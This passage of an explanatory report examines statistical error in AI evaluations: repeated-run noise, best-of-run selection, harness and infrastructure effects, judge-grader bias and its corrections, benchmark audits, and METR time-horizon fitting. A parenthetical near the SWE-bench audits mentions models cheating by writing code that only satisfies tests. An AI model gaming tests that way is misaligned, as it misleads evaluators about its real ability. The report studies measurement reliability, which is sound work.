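Noise can be much larger on small tests with an AI judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of an identical set-up on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require agents to use tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task independently had a 69% chance of success on every run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it would be smaller if the agent always solved some tasks or always failed others. The judge may explain part of the difference, because it writes new marking criteria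 each time it grades a task, so the 5.4 points include noise from both the agent and the judge.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Two recent findings seem to conflict on whether repeated runs are worthwhile. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around its score by only 14%, and the largest reduction for any model was 23%. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation to average out. Wang, however, finds that averaging over repeated answers can greatly increase the power of a comparison.

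Much of the disagreement disappears when the error in one model's score is distinguished from the error in the difference between two models' scores. Testing both models on the same questions cancels much of the error that the choice of questions adds to the difference. It cancels none of the run-to-run variation, because the random fluctuations in the two models' answers are independent. Run-to-run variation therefore makes up a larger share of the error in a difference than in a single score.

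The table splits the variance in the 1,000-question example, assuming run-to-run variation accounts for 0.05 of each model's 0.16 variance per question.

| | One model's score | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the choice of questions | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| Variance from run to run | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Standard error, one answer per question | 1.26 points | 1.13 points |
| Standard error, ten answers per question | 1.07 points | 0.62 points |

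Ten answers per question reduce the standard error of a single score by 15% and the standard error of the difference between two models' scores by 45%. Wang found a similar effect when comparing two training methods on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. After he averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of each model), the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

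The main source of error can also depend on temperature. On a benchmark called CRUXEval, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed most of the error in a difference between two models' scores at temperature 0.2, while run-to-run variation contributed most at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, so their results could be different at other temperatures. Even with five runs and a paired analysis, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. For a single score, they estimate that repeating questions is worthwhile only when a new, checked problem takes more resources than about 3.5 extra answers.

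Repeated runs make estimates more precise, and they can also show whether a model fails consistently. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that two models with equal accuracy can fail differently. One might always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks each time.

With enough repetition, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models taking a true-or-false test, where one answers each question correctly 60% of the time and the other 61%. Enough repeated answers would show that the second model is better, although both would score 100% if they gave their majority answer from many attempts. Evaluators still have to decide how large a difference matters.

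### Publishing the best of several runs

Averaging several runs makes a score more precise, but publishing only the best run overstates the model's performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of twenty 1.87. With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of the SWE-bench Verified experiments, these gaps are 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8 points. A developer who publishes the best of ten runs would therefore appear to lead an equally good competitor who ran the test once by 2.3 points on average. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this bias.

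*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 Arena points. In another, a family of models with a lower average score outranked a better family whose developer had submitted only one model. Some of the gain from picking the best version can be real, since versions may differ in quality. But the top version's score tends to be too high, because that version is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Developers can correct this by running the chosen version again and publishing only the new result.

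The measure *pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which is different from choosing the best whole run. It is legitimate if users can also retry and recognise a correct solution, but it gives much higher scores than a single attempt. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's single-attempt score would therefore show a gap of 18.5 points even if the two agents were identical.

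### Noise from test infrastructure

An agent's score depends partly on the memory and time limits of the computer it works on. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time.

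Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use approaches that needed more memory, so the test measured something slightly different under generous limits than under strict ones.

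The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran a model ten times on each of 227 problems, and five times the memory raised its score by 1.54 points. The company advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and match. The 3-point figure comes mainly from one benchmark and Anthropic's own models, so it is reasonable as a warning but not as a general threshold.

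Repeating a test on the same computers does not remove this error. Running the test on different days may average out some of the error, since Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, although it did not measure this formally. Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks a model attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 334 of 477 problems, its reported score would be 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%. A fair comparison with another model would score both on only those 477 problems.

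### One model with two scores

A much larger gap can come from the *harness*, the software that presents the test to a model and manages its memory of earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing a model's play with people's. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

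The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
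| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six, but picking the best explains little of the gap. The best Provider Adapter score is only 1.6 points above the average for that harness, and the gap is still 35.9 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the lower one. More runs on the Standard harness would give a more precise estimate of Astra's performance there, but a sampling interval around 62.7% would not indicate how Astra would score on the other harness.

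ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives only the higher of the two scores where it claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

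Even the 55 points may not be purely a difference in ability, because a shared harness can hold back one model more than another. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI had trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning available, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The 38.3% can't simply replace the 7.8% in the comparison with Astra, because OpenAI measured it on the public games, whereas Astra's scores come from a separate set that ARC Prize does not fully release.

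## Wrong answer keys and imperfect graders

A grader's mistakes change a model's score even when its performance stays the same, unlike a harness, which changes the performance itself. Adding questions doesn't remove a grader's consistent bias, because the bias affects the new questions too. The size of that bias depends heavily on how common the counted outcome is.

### How grader errors shift a rate

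Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model gives harmful answers. Let p be the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average the evaluators will see

observed rate = s·p + f(1 − p)

The formula also works for a capability test, with correct answers in place of harmful ones.

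Suppose a grader flags 90% of harmful answers (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (f = 0.02), and it marks 10,000 answers. (These figures, and others below without a named source, are hypothetical.) If 5,000 answers are harmful, the grader flags 4,500 of them and 100 of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46% when the true rate is 50%. If only 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of them and 198 of the other 9,900. The measured rate is then 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about 69% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

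Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If half of a model's answers were harmful, the measured rate would be 46%, an error most evaluators could accept. But a true rate of 1% would be measured as 2.9%, nearly triple, and even a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 2%. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias.

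The bias is f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p, which is the share of answers that are false alarms minus the share that are missed cases. For this grader, the two cancel at a true rate of about 17%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. If the grader has the same error rates on two models' answers, the observed gap between the models is (s − f) times the true gap, or 88% of it here.

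### Inverting the formula

Evaluators who know s and f can solve for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This turns 46% back into 50% and 2.88% back into 1%. Epidemiologists, who have the same problem with diagnostic tests, call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It requires s to be greater than f, since otherwise the grader flags harmless answers at least as often as harmful ones.

In practice nobody knows s and f exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, answers that both people and the grader have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when the calibration set contains m₁ real cases and m₀ non-cases. Writing q for the observed rate and n for the number of machine-graded answers, it is

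variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The first term comes from the test and shrinks as n grows. The other two come from the calibration set and shrink only if humans mark more answers. The table applies the formula to 10,000 machine-graded answers, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers in the calibration set.

| | True rate 50% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
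| Observed rate | 46% | 2.9% |
| False alarms among flagged answers | 2% | 69% |
| Corrected 95% interval, s and f known exactly | 48.9% to 51.1% | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Corrected 95% interval, s and f estimated | 47.2% to 52.8% | 0% to 3.2% |

At a corrected rate of 1%, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, f. An f of 2% means four mistakes in 200 harmless answers, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. That range includes the observed 2.9%, so every flag could be a false alarm. Narrowing the corrected interval to ±0.5 points would take about 8,600 hand-marked harmless answers, almost as many as the grader itself marked.

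At low rates it is usually better to have people review everything the grader flags. In this example they would read 288 answers and confirm 90, for a rate of 0.9%. The only remaining error would be the ten harmful answers that the grader missed. (If the true rate is low enough, the test may contain no harmful answers at all, which needs other methods.)

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

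If only 1% of answers are harmful, evaluators would have to mark about 20,000 random answers by hand to find 200 harmful ones for a calibration set. They tend instead to take harmful answers from elsewhere and hope that the grader behaves the same way on those as on the answers being evaluated.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this by using a random sample of the answers under test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any data in which a machine-learning system supplies cheap predictions and experiments supply a few true values. Its intervals are valid without any assumption about how the system makes its predictions. For a grader, the simplest version is

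estimate = machine-graded rate on the large sample + average of (human mark − machine mark) on the small sample

The second part estimates the grader's bias directly. When the true rate is 50%, the human marks in the small sample will on average be 4 points higher than the machine marks, and adding 4 to the machine's 46 gives 50.

Suppose people mark 400 random answers and the grader marks 10,000 others. The human marks alone would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, which would take nearly 1,500 human marks to match without the grader. The combined estimate is more precise because human and machine marks usually agree, so the differences between them vary much less than the marks themselves.

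At a true rate of 1%, adding the 10,000 machine marks raises the standard error from 0.50 points with the 400 human marks alone to 0.73, because the grader's false alarms add more variation than its correct flags remove. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that multiplies every machine mark by a number λ. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only human marks, and with λ = 1 it is the simple version above. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even if the grader is biased, and the right choice of λ keeps the variance no larger than with human marks alone. The best value in this example is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.43 points, a small improvement on human marks alone.

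The two corrections rely on different assumptions. The inverted formula needs s and f to be the same on the calibration set as on the test, but the true rate can differ between them. Prediction-powered inference needs the small sample to represent the large one. If the true rate were 50% in the large sample but 25% in the small one, the average difference between human and machine marks would be 1 point instead of 4, and the estimate would be 47%. When Lee and colleagues varied the true rate in the calibration set in simulations, only the inverted formula stayed unbiased.

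### Testing the corrections on language-model graders

Lee and colleagues simulated a poor grader, which accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 calibration answers, and they ran 10,000 tests at each of 21 true accuracies. Without correction for the grader's mistakes, 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies.

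They then tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and users' votes as the correct answers. For each of six models, they used a random tenth of the votes to calibrate the grader and the rest to check the result, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction reduced the bias for every model. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders they examined on this data was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human marks to score the test answers directly, without a machine grader.

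Lee and colleagues also derive how accurate a grader must be before the correction can beat human marks alone. If machine grading is free and unlimited, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. GPT-4.1-mini did pass the test on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a grader is good enough also depends on the task.

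Comparing models is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when a grader is calibrated on one model's answers and the same s and f are reused for another model. Suppose the grader has s = 0.8 and f = 0.3 on model A's answers, but f = 0.4 on model B's, because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. If A's true accuracy is 60% and B's is 55%, the grader marks 60% of A's answers and 62% of B's as correct. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 64%. B is less accurate than A, but the correction increases its apparent lead from 2 points to 4, because it divides the gap between the two scores by s − f, which is 0.5 here.

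Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. He had two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders did reasonably well on mathematics, with s − f between 0.40 and 0.67. On biology, Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. At 0.09, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 11 points in the corrected one. One biology comparison with shared calibration gave a confidently negative result when the true difference was positive. The uncorrected grades were also unreliable. In mathematics, Mistral Large's grades showed a difference of 4.6 points when the true difference was 0.3 points in the opposite direction.

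In Fiedler's simulations, a version of prediction-powered inference with separate human marks for each model kept its coverage close to 95%, even when the grader treated the two models very differently. Those simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, so real results could be worse. He recommends that evaluators estimate s − f separately for each model before they trust any corrected comparison, which requires some of the human marking that shared calibration was meant to save. Neither correction can remove the human markers' own mistakes, since both treat the human mark as the truth.

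### Three benchmark audits

Many benchmarks use a program instead of a human or AI judge to compare each output with an answer key or run a set of software tests. A wrong key produces the same mistake on every run and for every model, so people can't detect it from the scores alone and have to check the questions.

Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that even expert checking can miss most errors. When the benchmark came out, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026)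 lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If about 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught roughly one faulty problem in eight. A low error rate from an audit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, unless the auditors can show that they would have found the errors.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had mostly caused the program to reject correct answers. The size of the effect is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. This is barely possible arithmetically.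 Removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise its score from 35% to about 41%, and to reach 69% it would also have to solve all 12 corrected problems after previously failing all of them. The two scores also come from different sources and dates, so other changes probably contributed.

Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, and outsiders can check very little of the audit because only 12 problems are public. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from other faults, such as unclear wording, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of problems on which a correct answer was marked wrong.

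OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of a deliberately unrepresentative part of the benchmark, the 138 problems out of 500 that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining seven had assorted problems.

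The 59.4% figure cannot be applied directly to the other 362 problems. If the same share of the whole benchmark were impossible, no model could score above about 41%, but the best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit supports a minimum estimate of 82 faulty problems out of 500, or 16%. It would also miss most tests that accept bad solutions, because these would mostly be on problems that o3 passed, which the engineers did not review.

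OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to screen out those with these faults. In February it recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

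The difference between 200 and 249 roughly shows how much the result depends on who judges the tasks. It doesn't reflect any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed, because neither group reviewed them. OpenAI also ran both audits, with reviewers it recruited, on benchmarks that its own models compete on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives some outside support for the February result, since it labels that benchmark "Flawed" after a separate review.

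### Ceilings from faulty questions

If no model can pass a faulty question, the maximum score on a benchmark is 1 − b, where b is the share of faulty questions. The table compares this maximum with scores models reached before each audit. The FrontierMath score is for GPT-5.4 Pro, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Benchmark | Questions | Judged faulty | Maximum if no faulty question can be passed | Score reached |
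|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original version | 300 | 128 | 57% | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 82 | 84% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agent review | 731 | 200 | 73% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' review | 731 | 249 | 66% | 80.3% |

If the highest achievable score on FrontierMath was 57% rather than 100%, a model that scored 50% had solved about 88% of the problems it could have got right.

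On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score was above the supposed maximum, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and accept an incomplete fix. On others, a model may guess the unstated requirement or remember it from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not, along with the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over the previous six months. (Cheating, such as writing code that only satisfies the tests, can also earn undeserved passes, and evaluators' choices about how to score it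 affect time horizons.)

Faulty questions matter most when a model solves nearly all of the sound ones. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and every model fails them. A model that solves half of the sound questions fails 58% of the benchmark, and just over a quarter of those failures come from faulty questions. A model that solves 95% of the sound questions fails about 20% of the benchmark, and about four fifths of those failures come from faulty questions, so a researcher who studied them to find the model's weaknesses would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

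Rankings can go wrong for the same reason. If a is a model's success rate on sound questions and c its success rate on faulty ones, then

score = (1 − b)·a + b·c

Suppose model A solves 95% of the sound questions and gets credit for none of the faulty ones, while model B solves 85% of the sound questions and gets credit for half of the faulty ones because it saw their answers in training. If 16% of the questions are faulty (b = 0.16), A scores 79.8% and B scores 79.4%, so a 10-point difference on the sound questions shrinks to 0.4 points overall. As both models approach 100% on the sound questions, the gap between their scores depends more and more on c, the share of faulty questions each gets credit for, which reflects luck and memory rather than skill.

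Deleting the known faulty questions and rescoring both models helps only if the auditors looked for faults evenly across the questions. The 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were all found among problems that o3 had trouble with, so deleting them would raise o3's score more than the score of a model that failed on different problems. To avoid favouring one model, auditors also need to check a random sample of the questions, including ones that every model passes.

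## Time horizons and the error a fitted curve adds

A time horizon has all the errors of an ordinary benchmark score, plus one that comes from fitting a curve. METR uses the curve to convert success rates on a few hundred tasks into a single task length. The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models, because their horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the test.

### How METR computes a horizon

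METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for the other 29% and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

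METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with task length along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4. Solving for t gives

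80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.099 and the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026. A small change in slope has a large effect on the relationship between the two horizons. With a slope of 0.7 and the same 80% horizon, the 50% horizon would be 8.6 hours instead of 12.

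To choose h and β, METR uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the values that make the observed results most probable. In practice it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of attempts that passed and w is a weight, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

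The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap with three levels. METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve to every redrawn dataset. It can't redraw only the attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's public data for this suite, but the precision of a horizon depends much more on the number of tasks, which is 228.

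Ignoring the correlation between runs can also bias estimates. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* fits a different model to METR's data and gives a toy example in which a correlation of 0.1 between runs produces an estimate of 0.373 for a parameter whose true value is 0.5. More data of the same kind would not correct this bias.

### Easy tasks and the estimate for hard ones

Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts at an easy task and fails one of them. If the curve predicts 90% success, the probability of that sequence of results is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9%. If the curve predicts 99.9%, the probability is 0.1%, which is about 39 times lower, a difference of 3.7 in log-likelihood.

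An error of the same size on a hard task lowers the log-likelihood far less. If the model passes four of ten attempts, predicting 30% instead of 40% lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.23. It would take 16 such tasks to outweigh the one failure on the easy task. Fitting by maximum likelihood therefore flattens the curve, making its predictions about short tasks less confident. Since the curve has only two parameters, flattening it at one end also changes its predictions at the other.

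METR tested this by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The new horizons imply a slope of about 0.95, compared with 0.6 for the real results. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

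| Task length | Real results (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | No failures below 15 minutes (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves almost agree at 4 hours and then diverge. Results from much longer tasks would show which is more accurate, but the longest tasks in the suite take 30 hours, and the first curve still predicts 37% success at that length. METR found no comparable drop for other models, whose horizons were further from the length of the longest tasks.

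### Other ways to fit the curve

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's software also made the curves too flat. The software subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it maximised, which pulled every slope towards zero. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates, but METR had no good reason to prefer flat curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because METR applied the same penalty to every redrawn dataset.

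METR's March note also compares the logistic curve with 11 alternatives. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so no prediction can exceed 99.5%. Another minimises squared error instead of maximising likelihood, which penalises a 99.9% prediction much less when the true rate is 90%. Others use no formula and follow the average success rate at each task length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

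Some evidence favors a logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models. METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The single-slope curve was the most accurate. Nguyen and Fithian later found that it beat METR's usual curve on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 under the shared slope, 30% below the headline estimate. The case for 8.4 hours isn't conclusive, because a slope that works well for AI models in general could be wrong for the strongest one.

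In another check, METR removed the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and which developers could have trained their models on. Most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from removing five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every attempt, and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

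Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model also does well on other code-optimisation tasks. The 40% drop is therefore weak evidence of contamination, but it shows how much a few tasks can change the time horizon of a model near the top of the suite.

### Errors in the human times

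METR's curve-fitting treats every human completion time as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest tasks rely most on estimates. In January, METR reported that it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Errors in the listed task times don't average out. A task with a listed time of 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that METR overestimated than a longer one that it underestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR expects this to make 50% horizons too long for the most capable models, but it expects the noise to make 80% horizons too short, because they are more sensitive to long tasks whose listed times are too low.

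As a simple correction, METR capped every task at eight hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. It also tried a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more noise to the data to find out what noise does to the estimate. METR multiplied the human times by random factors, with a variance λ times that of the errors it believed were already there. At each λ it created 200 noisy datasets and refitted the curve to each. It then described the results with

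horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(cλ)

and estimated c. Setting λ to −1 represents taking away the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed one times e^(−c).

The correction reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that c was about 0.45. At that value, doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the horizon by 56% on average. In individual datasets, adding enough noise to roughly double the variance changed the horizon by anything from 0% to +150%. METR also could not check whether the formula still works for negative λ, because it has no data with less noise than the original. It considers any reduction from 0% to 60% possible.

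METR repeated the correction with other curves. In the table, the uncorrected values follow from METR's corrected values and the percentage changes it reports.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
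| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The correction narrows the range of the four curves' time horizon estimates from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours, which suggests that noise in the human times caused much of the disagreement. It also makes the shared slope look better, since that curve's estimate was already close to the corrected values.

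Other errors in the human times could make the estimated horizons too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong with code written mostly by AI, reports that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledges that this shortens the measured task lengths, and that using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%.

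Random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the right comparison group, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Who belongs in that group is partly a matter of definition. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it timed.

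### Which errors the published interval includes

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task tested. If a bootstrap redraw omits most of the hard tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve declines so slowly that it reaches 50% success at a task length far beyond the longest one tested.

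| Source of error | Size of the effect on 50% horizons | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, and variation between attempts | 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Using only private tasks | −40% for Opus 4.6 | Largely, as one possible selection of tasks |
| Regularization mistake | Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% | No (METR has corrected it) |
| Shape of the curve | Up to −35% for recent models | No |
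| Random errors in human times | About −25% to −40% for Opus 4.6, very uncertain | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47% | No |

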